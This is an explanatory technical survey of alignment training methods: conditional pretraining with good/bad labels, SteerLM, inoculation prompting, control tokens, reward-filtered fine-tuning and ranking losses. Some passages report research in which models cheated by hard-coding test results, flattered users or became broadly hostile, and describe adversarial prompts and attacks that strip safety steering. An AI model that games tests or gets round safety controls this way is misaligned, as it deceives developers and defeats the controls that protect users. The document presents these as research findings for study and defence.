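Labelling individual sentences worked much better than giving each document one label. Sentence labels also suit the data, because a long forum thread may contain a single insult. To generate text, the researchers started with the "good" token and set the probability of the "bad" token to zero, so the model couldn't switch to "bad" partway through. They left a random 1% of sentences unlabelled, which slightly improved the model's predictions of ordinary text.

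The experiment covered three tasks, which were avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal information such as e-mail addresses, and following the standard style guide for Python code. Every model had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens, roughly the right amount of data for that size. The alternatives to ordinary pretraining differ in how they handle bad text.

| Training method | Treatment of bad text | Result |
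|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Drops documents with a low average score and repeats the rest | Best or second best at avoiding bad output; largest loss of general ability on two of three tasks |
| Unlikelihood | Lowers the probability of each token in a bad sentence | Large gain on toxicity, small gains elsewhere |
| Reward-weighted losses | Train on bad sentences with a smaller weight | Small gains, with a clear loss of general ability |
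| Conditional training | Trains on bad sentences at full weight, after a "bad" label | Best overall trade-off |

The average toxicity score was 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with conditional training. The score is the probability of toxicity that a classifier assigned to each sample, averaged over 4,096 samples generated without a prompt. Both numbers are small because most text is harmless. The same classifier also supplied the training signal, as in Quark's toxicity test.

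The weakness of the reward-weighted losses follows from their formula, which multiplies the log-likelihood of each sentence by $\exp(R/\beta)$, where $R$ is the sentence's reward. In the toxicity experiment, $R$ ran from −1 to 0, and the simpler of the two losses used $\beta = 1$. A sentence that the classifier scored as certainly toxic therefore still had $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of the weight of a perfectly clean one. The model was still trained to imitate toxic sentences, though less strongly, and had no label to distinguish them from clean ones.

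Conditional training largely preserved general ability on language tasks. The model was slightly better than an ordinarily pretrained one at guessing the last word of a passage, and it came closest of the feedback methods to ordinary pretraining on a set of text-classification tasks after further training. All the feedback methods did worse than ordinary pretraining on HumanEval, a test in which models write short programs, and only filtering caught up when each model had 100 attempts per problem. Conditional training also made the output somewhat less varied. On these results, labelling is better for reducing toxicity, but filtering is a reasonable choice for improving code quality.

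Korbak and colleagues then asked whether the labels needed to be there from the start. They took models that had completed 50% or 90% of ordinary pretraining and used labelled text for the remainder. The fully labelled run ended at 0.0013 detected personal details per character, compared with 0.0018 for the run with labels for the last half and 0.0023 for the run with labels for the last tenth. The gap was larger under adversarial prompting, where the fully labelled model took ten rounds to reach the score that a fine-tuned model reached after one.

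This comparison favours early labels, but it doesn't isolate timing. A model that gets labels only from halfway through training gets half as much labelled text and also has to learn two new tokens, which caused a visible setback over the first 100 million tokens of fine-tuning. Korbak and colleagues link the result to the quantity of feedback. They also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty for fine-tuning, but left it out because their runs could not compete with supervised fine-tuning. So the paper shows that labelled pretraining beats labelled fine-tuning at a very small scale, but leaves the comparison with RLHF open.

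### Several qualities at once

A good/bad label puts every preference on one scale. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaces it with ratings of each answer from 0 to 9, written as ordinary text, such as quality 6, toxicity 0, humour 9 and helpfulness 5. The user can change the ratings for each request, whereas RLHF builds a single compromise into the weights.

SteerLM has four steps:

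1. Train a model on human ratings to predict seven attributes of an answer: quality, toxicity, violence, helpfulness, creativity, humour and inappropriateness.
2. Use it to rate the answers in other datasets.
3. Fine-tune a language model to write each answer, given the prompt and the ratings.
4. Request answers with a quality of 9, rate what comes back, and fine-tune again on those answers with the ratings they actually received.

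The last step resembles a single round of Quark. The attribute predictor in step 1 is effectively a reward model. SteerLM avoids the PPO loop and does no sampling until step 4.

Dong and colleagues tested SteerLM on a 43-billion-parameter model and a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, using 80 prompts with GPT-4 as the judge. The larger model reached 104.2% of ChatGPT 3.5's score and the smaller one 102.6%, compared with 94.2% for an RLHF version of the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA and 93.2% for its SFT counterpart. None of these baselines started from the same model and data as SteerLM, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the advantage came from the attribute labels. Still, the recipe could produce a chat model that was competitive for 2023.

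*HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that nothing in the original SteerLM method explicitly makes the answers follow the requested attributes. The model only learns from examples that pair answers with ratings. The paper's revised method, SteerLM 2.0, samples several answers from the original SteerLM model and uses the attribute predictor's ratings to calculate how likely each should be. It then trains the model towards those probabilities with a KL loss. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), a re-implemented SteerLM moved far from its SFT model on dialogue and ended with very high perplexity. A model conditioned on written feedback from GPT-3.5 stayed close to the SFT model, as did one trained with DPO. This result comes from one re-implementation on one task, but it fits the idea that a pretrained model can already interpret written criticism, while it must be trained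 to interpret a row of digits.

### What the model keeps from bad text

Conditional training has an advantage over filtering because the model can learn from bad text. A rude forum post may still contain facts and grammar, and a model that has seen insults is better able to recognise them. But, as with Quark, the model also learns to write such text on request, so its good behaviour depends on which label it is given.

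Some developers want a model that can produce low-rated text on request. Dong and colleagues suggest that a game designer might ask for a toxic character. In a general assistant, this ability is a liability and is hard to remove. The Quark paper proposes deleting the embeddings of its low-reward tokens before release, but this works only if the labels have tokens of their own. A developer can't delete "Bad" or the digits SteerLM uses as ratings, because the model also needs them for ordinary text.

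An adversarial prompt can also elicit bad output despite a "good" token. Korbak and colleagues had another language model write such prompts over ten rounds, keeping the token in place throughout. The most effective prompts they list raised the average toxicity of replies to 0.96 for the ordinary model but only 0.16 for the conditionally trained one. On personal information, however, the worst listed prompts drew more from the conditionally trained model, at 0.058 details per character against 0.036 for the ordinary model. Those prompts were rows of e-mail addresses, which make more addresses a very likely continuation. On all three tasks, average scores were still rising after the tenth round.

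In 2025, two groups made use of this dependence on labels in a method called *inoculation prompting*. Fine-tuning data often teaches a useful skill together with a bad habit. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the bad habit, then leaves it out when the model is in use. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. The bad label here is an ordinary sentence, and the absence of a label serves as the good one. Their paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, cites conditional pretraining as a related method.

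The method also worked on more serious habits. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2 model on programs that cheated by hard-coding the expected test results. When the training prompts asked for code that passed only the given test, the model later cheated less and wrote more correct programs. With two of the four prompt wordings, it outperformed the original model, even though every training example cheated. Tan and colleagues used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to reduce *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, makes a model hostile in unrelated conversations.

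They attribute this to the instruction making the bad habit less surprising. If the instruction already makes Spanish answers likely, those answers produce little loss, so training puts little pressure on the model to change its behaviour elsewhere. In line with this, Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training usually suppressed it better afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four settings. The explanation is incomplete, because their instructions worked on Qwen 2 even though none of them made the model cheat before training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that, in practice, prompts often fail to bring out harmful behaviour, perhaps because the model refuses.

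Inoculation is sensitive to wording. In a test on flattery, Wichers and colleagues told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct, and the method lost much of its effect when they changed "Behave" to "Respond". The unwanted behavior also remains in the model. Tan and colleagues could still bring out broad misalignment with a system prompt about the security of the model's code, though they had never trained with that prompt. Both papers tested only supervised fine-tuning.

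### Taking the control signal out of the text

One way to avoid the risk that a model may learn bad text along with its label is not to train the model itself. In *MOSAIC*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) freeze a finished Llama model and learn only a few control tokens for each safety rule. Each token is a vector in the model's embedding space and has no corresponding word. To switch on a rule, the operator puts its tokens before the user's request. A service could thus apply the alcohol and betting rules for children but not for adults, using the same model for both.

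For a request that an active rule covers, training raises the likelihood of a fixed refusal. For a harmless request $x$, the loss includes a term that keeps the model's answer as it would have been without the tokens:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid z_S, x)\big),$$

where $z_S$ stands for the tokens of the active rules. The frozen model provides the target itself, so this requires no further human labels.

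When Peng and colleagues trained each rule's tokens separately and then used them together, one rule tended to dominate the others. With two rules active, the model refused about half of the requests it should have refused, and with three, about a third. They therefore trained on combinations of rules. Five rules have 31 possible combinations, and the number roughly doubles with each new rule, so they fixed the amount of training data for each combination size and divided it among the combinations of that size.

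The test used requests about addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex that mainstream models answer by default. The results are for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with GPT-5 as the judge.

| Method | Trained parameters | One rule: correct refusals | One rule: wrong refusals | Four rules: correct refusals | Four rules: wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | None | 76.7% | 10.2% | 44.5% | 13.9% |
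| SFT with LoRA | 33.6 million | 99.4% | 7.3% | 98.9% | 6.1% |
| MOSAIC, five tokens per rule | 20,500 per rule | 99.8% | 4.3% | 100.0% | 1.8% |

With only 100 test requests per category, MOSAIC and SFT are practically tied on correct refusals. MOSAIC's advantages are that it wrongly refuses fewer requests and that an operator can remove its rules. The tokens hardly changed the model's general knowledge, as it scored 0.552 on the MMLU exam questions without them and 0.551 or 0.552 with them. But the method teaches only refusal, which is much easier to trigger than a better answer, and Peng and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion parameters. They also didn't test whether a determined user could talk the model out of a rule, which matters because the tokens are in the same input as the user's text.

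Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, address it by extending conditional pretraining. They start from a simple decomposition. Suppose that text comes in several kinds $k$, such as encyclopedia articles and forum posts. Given the preceding text $c$, an ordinary model predicts the next token $v$ as

$$P(v \mid c) = \sum_k P(k \mid c)\,P(v \mid k, c).$$

The model has to infer the kind of text, $k$, from the preceding text, $c$, so whoever writes $c$ controls the inference. A few sentences in the style of a forum can make the model continue in that style. If the model receives $k$ separately, it no longer has to estimate $P(k \mid c)$.

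Castillo and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, has two parts. An encoder takes a list of features that the next stretch of text should or shouldn't have, and a decoder writes the text. Information passes from the encoder to the decoder but not back, so the words of a prompt can't alter the control signal directly. The model has 844 controls instead of one good/bad label. Castillo and colleagues derived them from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down the internal activity of another model, here Gemma 3, into features that people can often interpret. They filtered and merged these features and used them to label every segment of the pretraining text automatically.

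A model can ignore a control signal if the preceding text is enough to predict what comes next. Splicing pieces of different documents together made the context less informative and the controls more useful for prediction. The model also learns to predict the features of the next segment, so it can supply its own control signal when the operator doesn't set one. An operator can steer the model with examples of the desired quality or a sentence describing it.

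The main test was whether steering survives an adversary. Castillo and colleagues steered each model towards a concept, then used another language model to search for a phrase that, added to the user's request, would remove the concept from the reply. Mancelle-3B kept 92% of its original concept score when steered from examples and 88% when steered from a description. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, steered by an ordinary prompt, kept 26%. For a fairer comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned Pythia, which is similar to Mancelle-3B in size and training. Pythia kept 73% when fine-tuned to follow a SteerLM-style list of the same features and 85% when fine-tuned to follow written instructions. Without an attack, the instruction-tuned Pythia followed its instructions more strongly than Mancelle-3B followed its controls.

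The difference grew with the strength of the attack. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning removed 2 of 37 concepts from Mancelle-3B when it was steered from examples, 11 of 33 from the SteerLM-style model and 21 of 47 from the instruction-following model. When attackers could optimise input vectors directly, Mancelle-3B kept at least 81% of its score and the two Pythia models kept 33% to 42%. Even with the separate channel, attacks that wrote into the model's internal layers removed most of the steering, and a user may be able to influence the features that the model predicts for itself.

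Part of the benefit seems to come from the design. In a smaller experiment, a 412-million-parameter version with the control channel and an ordinary 399-million-parameter model used the same data and training recipe. After the attacks, the version with the control channel scored 1.25 to 1.50 on a concept scale from 0 to 2, while the ordinary model scored at most 0.83.

All this takes more computation than a good/bad label. Labelling took only 5% to 10% of the computing budget because the researchers reused a small dataset for nearly ten passes. They estimate that labelling fresh text for a single pass would take about half as much computation as pretraining. Mancelle-3B also scored lower on MMLU, with 35.0% against 38.6% for Pythia and 57.0% for Qwen, which had trained on more than twenty times as much text. Castillo and colleagues attribute the gap with Pythia to the repeated data. Nobody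 has published a run at the scale of a current frontier model, so it is unknown whether the robustness would persist at that scale.

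## What happens when a model is trained only on its best answers?

Reward-filtered fine-tuning discards a model's bad answers and runs ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the good ones. Training with control tokens keeps the bad answers, so the model learns from them and then has to avoid writing them.

### The loop and its variants

All versions of the method share the same loop:

1. Sample $n$ answers to each prompt.
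2. Score them with a reward model or a verifier.
3. Keep the best answer to each prompt, or every answer above a threshold.
4. Fine-tune on the kept answers and go back to step 1.

Sampling, scoring and fine-tuning happen at separate times, so the hardware only has to hold one model at once, compared with PPO's four.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had a model write out its reasoning and an answer to each problem, and kept the reasoning that led to the right answer. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to human preferences by scoring answers with a reward model and keeping the best one for each prompt.

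Sampling takes a lot of compute, so *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) reuses each set of samples. A "Grow" step samples a large dataset and stores it with its scores. Several "Improve" steps then fine-tune the model on the stored data, each with a higher score threshold than the last. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) simplified this method for problems with a right answer and called it ReST-EM, after expectation-maximisation, the statistical procedure it follows.

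| Method | Answers per prompt | What it keeps | When it samples again | Which model it fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | One, by always choosing the likeliest token | Correct answers | After every round of fine-tuning | The original |
| RAFT | 8 to 32 | The best answer to each prompt | After every round, with a new batch of prompts | The current one |
| ReST | Many | Answers above a threshold that rises, for example, from 0.7 to 0.99 | After several rounds | The current one |
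| ReST-EM | 32 for mathematics, 64 for code | Correct answers, at most 10 per problem | After every round | The original |

RAFT's rule avoids Quark's problem with easy prompts because every prompt contributes exactly one example. The rule also suits Bradley-Terry reward models, whose scores are only meaningful when compared within a prompt. But when all eight answers to a prompt are bad, RAFT still trains on the best of them. A threshold would drop all eight, but it would also favour prompts on which high scores are easy to get.

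The choice of starting model affects how much the model forgets. Singh and colleagues compared restarting from the original model with continuing from the latest fine-tuned one on programming problems. Restarting made little difference on APPS, the benchmark they had trained on, but gave substantially better results on HumanEval, which they had not used for training.

### What the early experiments found

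The main RAFT experiment used LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, and 112,000 human comparisons of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Dong, Xiong and colleagues first ran SFT on the preferred answers, then continued training with either RAFT or PPO. Perplexity here measures how poorly the model predicts held-out preferred answers.

| Model | Average reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.772 | 3.781 |
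| PPO, KL coefficient 0.1 | 2.077 | 4.156 |
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.469 |
| RAFT, best of 8 | 2.143 | 3.921 |
| RAFT, best of 32 | 2.294 | 4.031 |

For comparison, the preferred answers in the dataset averaged 1.873. On 100 test prompts, human judges preferred the best-of-32 model to the more tightly constrained PPO model by 66 to 14, and to the other PPO model by 44 to 32. The RAFT runs took five to seven hours, and the fastest PPO run took 8.7 hours.

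Full PPO ran out of memory on the eight 48 GB GPUs, so Dong, Xiong and colleagues trained it with LoRA, while RAFT updated all the weights. RAFT's lower memory use is a practical advantage, but because the two were trained differently, the experiment doesn't show which algorithm is better when both fit on the hardware.

Gulcehre and colleagues tested ReST on machine translation, with a learned quality score as the reward. On a German-English benchmark, supervised training on human translations averaged 70.9 out of 100. One Grow step and four Improve steps raised this to 77.8, and a version with two Grow steps reached 83.1. PPO scored 71.6, which is so close to supervised training that it makes a weak baseline. Its score for overlap with human translations also dropped by nearly 8 points, which suggests that it was exploiting the reward.

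ReST did less well on human ratings than on reward scores. Raters preferred every version of it to the supervised model, but they ranked the versions differently than the reward model did. Gulcehre and colleagues concluded from the ratings that one Grow step was best, even though the reward kept rising with more steps.

The loop has a more reliable score when problems have a definite answer. Zelikman and colleagues trained GPT-J with STaR, and it correctly answered 72.5% of questions on a common-sense test. That is 12.5 points better than the same model fine-tuned to give answers without reasoning, and about the same as a fine-tuned model 30 times its size.

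With ReST-EM, Google's PaLM 2-L reached 41.9% on competition mathematics after three rounds. It reached 40.3% when Singh and colleagues sampled three times as many solutions in a single round, so sampling from an improved model helps somewhat. They also found that the model learned more from its own correct solutions than from human-written ones, even with one solution per question and the same 5,000 or so questions. They suspect this is because its own solutions are closer to what it would normally write.

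### Why filtering is nearly a policy gradient

Suppose that a correct answer has a reward of 1 and a wrong one has a reward of 0. The policy's success rate on a prompt is the total probability of the correct answers $C(x)$:

$$p(x) = \sum_{y \in C(x)} \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

$$\nabla_\theta\, p(x) = \sum_{y \in C(x)} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big].$$

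The right-hand side is the policy gradient. To estimate it, the trainer samples $N$ answers, adds up $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the correct ones and divides by $N$. SFT on the correct answers does the same, apart from the constant. Zelikman and colleagues used the same argument to describe STaR as an approximate policy gradient.

Training on the best answers matches the true gradient exactly only if the answers come from the current policy and the trainer takes a single step before sampling again. RAFT makes two passes over each batch, and STaR doesn't sample randomly, so both deviate from the true gradient.

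A method that discards every failure can still follow the policy gradient. Because $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ averages to zero over the policy's own answers, subtracting a baseline from every reward doesn't change the average update. With fresh samples, discarding the failures therefore makes the update noisier but doesn't change its average direction. This stops being true once the trainer takes many steps on the same answers. The failures then contain information about what to avoid, which the filter has discarded.

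A small change to the averaging gives a different objective. Suppose the trainer divides by the number of correct answers instead of by $N$. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, give a short proof that this follows the gradient of the *logarithm* of the success rate:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p(x) = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p(x)}{p(x)} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;\big|\; y \in C(x)\big].$$

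If none of the $N$ answers is correct, the trainer skips the prompt. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the effect of these skips. On average, the update is $\nabla_\theta\, p$ multiplied by

$$w(p) = \frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}.$$

For example, a model might generate eight answers to each of two prompts, one that it gets right 10% of the time and another that it gets right 90% of the time.

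| | Success rate 0.1 | Success rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of correct answers | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| Weight on $\nabla p$, dividing by all eight answers | 1 | 1 |
| Weight on $\nabla p$, dividing by the correct answers | 5.70 | 1.11 |
| The same with unlimited samples | 10 | 1.11 |

The plain policy gradient gives an extra percentage point of success the same weight whether the model rarely or usually solves the prompt. On a logarithmic scale, raising the success rate from 0.1 to 0.2 counts for 0.69, while raising it from 0.9 to 1.0 counts for only 0.11. *ANCORA* (2026) points out that when only one answer in eight is correct, dividing by the number of correct answers instead of the total gives that answer eight times the weight it would have in the plain policy gradient.

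The filtering rule therefore determines which objective a method follows. Pooling all the correct answers gives the plain version. Keeping one randomly chosen correct answer per prompt gives the logarithmic version, because its gradient is, on average, the mean gradient of all the correct answers. ReST-EM is in between because it keeps at most 10 correct solutions per problem. With 32 samples per problem, it would generate about 29 correct solutions to the easy problem and 3 to the hard one, and the cap would reduce the 29 to 10.

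Davis and Recht see no particular reason to prefer the logarithm. A flexible enough model that fully optimises either objective gives only correct answers. They compare the choice to picking between two standard classification losses, where the better one depends on the task. But real training stops well short of the optimum, and they accept that the choice of objective may affect the course of training.

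Tajwar and colleagues found that dividing by the number of successes can matter a lot. When they trained small models to solve mazes, this method with 4 attempts per maze beat a plain policy gradient with 128. On school mathematics it was slower at first but had overtaken the plain version by about the thirtieth pass through the data. The results support putting more weight on hard prompts, but they don't show that successes alone are enough, because the method also subtracts a baseline and so learns from failures too.

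### How far best-of-n moves a model

Reward models give graded scores, so there is no fixed set of correct answers. RAFT uses *best-of-n sampling*, in which the model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the highest-scoring one is kept, and then trains the model on the answers it kept. Developers can also use best-of-n sampling without any training, by generating $n$ answers to every request and showing the user only the highest-scoring one.

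The winner's distribution has a simple formula. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a fresh answer from the reference model scores no higher than $y$, and let $F^-(y)$ be the probability that it scores strictly lower. All $n$ answers score no higher than $y$ with probability $F(y)^n$. If no two different answers have the same score, then

$$\pi^{(n)}(y \mid x) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n.$$

When each individual answer is very improbable, this is close to $n\,F(y)^{n-1}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, so the log ratio between the two policies is $\ln n + (n-1)\ln F(y)$. The winner's value of $F$ behaves like the highest of $n$ random numbers between 0 and 1, and the logarithm of that number averages $-1/n$. Hence

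$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^{(n)} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) \approx \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n = 8$ this is $2.08 - 0.875$, or about 1.20 nats. For $n = 32$ it is 2.50, and even for $n = 1{,}000$ it is only 5.91. A threshold that keeps the top eighth of answers is stricter than best-of-8 and moves the model by $\ln 8$, or 2.08 nats.

This formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, although researchers had often treated it as exact. It is accurate when $n^2$ times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1, which is a reasonable assumption for long, open-ended answers, but it fails badly for short ones. If a model has just two possible answers, each with probability one half, the divergence cannot exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases.

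It also overstates the movement when a verifier gives only 0 or 1, because most answers are then tied. If ties are broken at random, best-of-8 moves the model 0.67 nats on the prompt with a success rate of 0.1 and 0.11 nats on the prompt with a success rate of 0.9.

Best-of-n improves answers considerably for this amount of movement. According to Beirami and colleagues, its win rate against a single answer from the reference model is at most $n/(n+1)$, or 89% for $n = 8$. If there are no ties, the eight candidates and the single answer are all equally likely to be the best of the nine, so one of the candidates wins with probability $8/9$.

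Repeating the process should compound the selection. If fine-tuning perfectly reproduced the distribution of best-of-8 answers, a second round would choose among eight answers that were each already the best of eight, which is equivalent to best-of-64. Ten rounds would be equivalent to best-of-$8^{10}$, which would be impractical to do directly because it takes about a billion samples per prompt, and would put the model nearly 20 nats from the original.

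### Putting best-of-n into the weights

Best-of-$n$ generates $n$ answers for each request at run time. Distillation is meant to train the model so that a single answer is as good as the one best-of-$n$ would have selected.

The simplest way to train a model on its best answers is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). This minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{(n)} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, so a perfect fit would reproduce the best-of-n distribution $\pi^{(n)}$. The fit in the RAFT experiments was far from perfect. The initial SFT model had an average reward of 0.772. At the start of training, the best of 8 answers averaged 2.48 and the best of 32 averaged 3.43. After many rounds of training, the final models averaged 2.143 for n = 8 and 2.294 for n = 32. Training therefore achieved roughly four fifths of the gain from best-of-8 and less than three fifths of the gain from best-of-32.

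Distillation methods such as BOND (best-of-N distillation) make use of the formula for $\pi^{(n)}$, which gives a target probability for any answer and not just for the winners. A trainer can then also minimise the divergence in the opposite direction. For improbable answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^{(n)}\big) \approx \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) - (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\ln F(y)\big] - \ln n.$$

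Minimising this is the same as maximising the RLHF objective with $\ln F(y)$ as the reward and $\beta = 1/(n-1)$, which is about 0.14 for best-of-8. The trainer can estimate $F(y)$ by sampling reference answers to the same prompt and taking the fraction that score no higher than $y$.

This reward depends only on an answer's rank among the reference model's answers. An answer at the median gets −0.69, one better than 90% of reference answers gets −0.11, and nothing can get more than 0. An answer that the reward model wildly overrates therefore gets no more than one that narrowly beats the reference model's best. $n$ doesn't have to be a whole number.

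The drawback of minimising the divergence in this direction is that it requires a policy gradient, because the expectation is over the policy's own answers. This brings back the reinforcement-learning step that SFT on the best answers avoids.

Distillation can also transfer the improvement to a different model. Dong, Xiong and colleagues trained the smaller GPT-Neo-2.7B on answers selected from LLaMA-7B, and its average reward rose from −1.23 to 0.739. It reached only 0.210 when trained on its own selected answers.

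### What the filter loses

Filtering removes the incorrect solutions, so the model can learn to imitate correct ones but not which step made an incorrect one fail. If the verifier checks only the final answer, the filter can also keep solutions that reached the right answer by luck, despite bad reasoning.

A prompt contributes nothing to training if every sampled answer fails. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, eight samples have only an 8% chance of including a correct answer, and even 192 samples will include none about one time in seven. In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) sampled 192 answers to each of 100 counting problems from Qwen3-4B-Base and found no correct answer for five of them. Davis and Recht point out that if neither the model nor the developer can produce a correct answer, no version of the algorithm can make progress.

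Zelikman and colleagues noticed that STaR stalled for this reason, so they added *rationalisation*. They showed the model the correct answer to a problem it had failed, asked it to write reasoning that led there, and then trained on the reasoning as if the hint had never been in the prompt. This sped up learning on arithmetic, but when Singh and colleagues tried it in preliminary experiments, it produced many more solutions with the right answer and wrong reasoning. *SERA* (2026) uses a less risky remedy. It assigns a larger share of the samples to prompts with low success rates, because the updates from these prompts shrink the most when the number of samples per prompt is fixed.

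Easy prompts also crowd out hard ones. In Chaudhry's mixed set, 34 of the 100 problems were hard, meaning the base model got at most one of eight attempts right. These problems supplied only 595 of the 7,961 kept answers, or 7%. As expected, the filtered models improved little, if at all, on 100 hard test problems. They scored between 23.3% and 29.7%, while the base model scored 29.0% when it always chose the most likely token. On the whole test, the model trained on the mixed set scored 69.6%, compared with 67.3% for the base model.

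Removing the uninformative prompts didn't solve the problem. When Chaudhry trained only on the 73 problems that the base model had solved in some but not all of eight attempts, the score was 66.9%. Three rounds of sampling and training on these problems raised it to 70.1%, closing about 30% of the gap to GRPO. The experiment covers only one synthetic task and one small model. However, poor tuning of the filter is unlikely to explain the gap, because Chaudhry tried nine configurations of single-round filtered fine-tuning on each set of training problems and only one of GRPO.

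The evidence is mixed on whether repeated rounds of best-of-n also reduce diversity. In principle they should, since each round concentrates the model on a smaller part of what it could write before, but the effect seems to depend on how long the loop runs and how the developer samples. In the RAFT experiments with best-of-8, the share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.250 to 0.230 at a conservative sampling temperature of 0.7, but rose to 0.263 at a temperature of 1. ReST-EM, which restarts from the original model and runs for only a few rounds, improved PaLM 2-L's chance of solving a problem at least once in $K$ attempts for every $K$ that Singh and colleagues tried. If the model had merely become more repetitive, it would have done worse than the original at large $K$.

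Training the current model for longer seems to give worse results. When Xiong and colleagues ran RAFT on mathematics problems, the randomness of the model's output fell quickly. RAFT learned faster than GRPO for the first 100 to 200 iterations and then fell behind, which they attribute to the model no longer exploring enough different solutions. The model can overfit much sooner if there are few prompts. On APPS, which has 2,342 training problems, ReST-EM's accuracy on those problems kept rising in the second round while its test accuracy fell.

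## How can a ranking loss replace the reinforcement-learning loop?

Reward-filtered fine-tuning scores answers only to decide which ones the model should copy. A ranking loss also uses the rejected answers. It compares the probabilities the policy gives to a better and a worse answer, and training adjusts the policy until the better one is more likely. Both answers exist before training starts, so the trainer can differentiate the loss directly, as in SFT, without sampling during training.

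### Likelihood as a measure of quality

The idea comes from research on summarisation. Training data usually has one reference summary per article, so ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of the reference summary but never compares two imperfect ones. In *BRIO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) used BART, a standard summariser of the time, to generate several summaries of each news article, then picked the best and the worst by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the reference. BART gave the best summary a higher probability than the worst only 54.8% of the time, compared with 79.6% after training with a ranking loss.

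Poor ranking matters because many generation methods search for likely text. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, found that ordinary fine-tuned summarisers got worse once the search covered more than a certain number of candidates, because the extra search found text that was more likely but not better. After a further stage of training, called sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), quality kept rising as candidates were added.

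They compared four losses for this stage. A simple ranking loss improved the overall ROUGE score by 4.27%. A version whose margin grew with the difference in quality improved it by 3.63%, and a loss that maximised expected quality by 3.47%. The differences are small, but they suggest that the order of the candidates carries most of the useful information.

Both papers ranked summaries by their similarity to a reference. SLiC-HF keeps the loss and ranks by human preference instead.

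### The loss

For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the SLiC-HF loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) \;-\; \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x).$$

The first term is a *hinge*. It falls in a straight line as the gap between the two log-probabilities widens, and it stays at zero once the gap reaches the margin $\delta$. Zhao and colleagues set $\delta = 1$, so the preferred answer has to be at least $e$, or about 2.7, times as likely as the rejected one. Here are two invented pairs:

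| | Violates the margin | Satisfies the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the preferred answer | −42.0 | −38.0 |
| Log-probability of the rejected answer | −41.5 | −40.2 |
| Gap | −0.5 | 2.2 |
| Hinge loss | 1.5 | 0 |
| Effect on the policy | Raises the preferred answer, lowers the rejected one | None |

A pair with a gap of 0.4 is in the right order but still has a loss of 0.6. Without a margin, training on a pair would stop as soon as the preferred answer was ahead. The margin also sets an end point, since widening the gap beyond it doesn't reduce the loss.

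While the margin is violated, the gradient of the hinge is

$$-\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x).$$

These are the same terms as in SFT and the policy gradient. Here the preferred answer has a weight of +1 and the rejected one has a weight of −1, whether the gap is −0.5 or −20.

The second term is SFT on a target $y_{\text{ref}}$, which can be a human-written summary or the best of the model's own samples. It is needed because the hinge depends only on the difference between the probabilities of two whole answers. A policy can satisfy the hinge by making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further, and its word-by-word predictions can deteriorate in the process. In BRIO, a model trained on the ranking loss alone could still score summaries but no longer write them. The SFT term serves the same purpose as RLHF's KL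 penalty without keeping a second copy of the model in memory.

Regularisation made little difference in the SLiC experiments. About 85% of the improvement remained when the 2022 study left it out. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, varied its weight from 0 to 500, and the win rate stayed between 67.3% and 67.8% according to an outside judge. Small learning rates and early stopping may already have kept these models close to their starting points.

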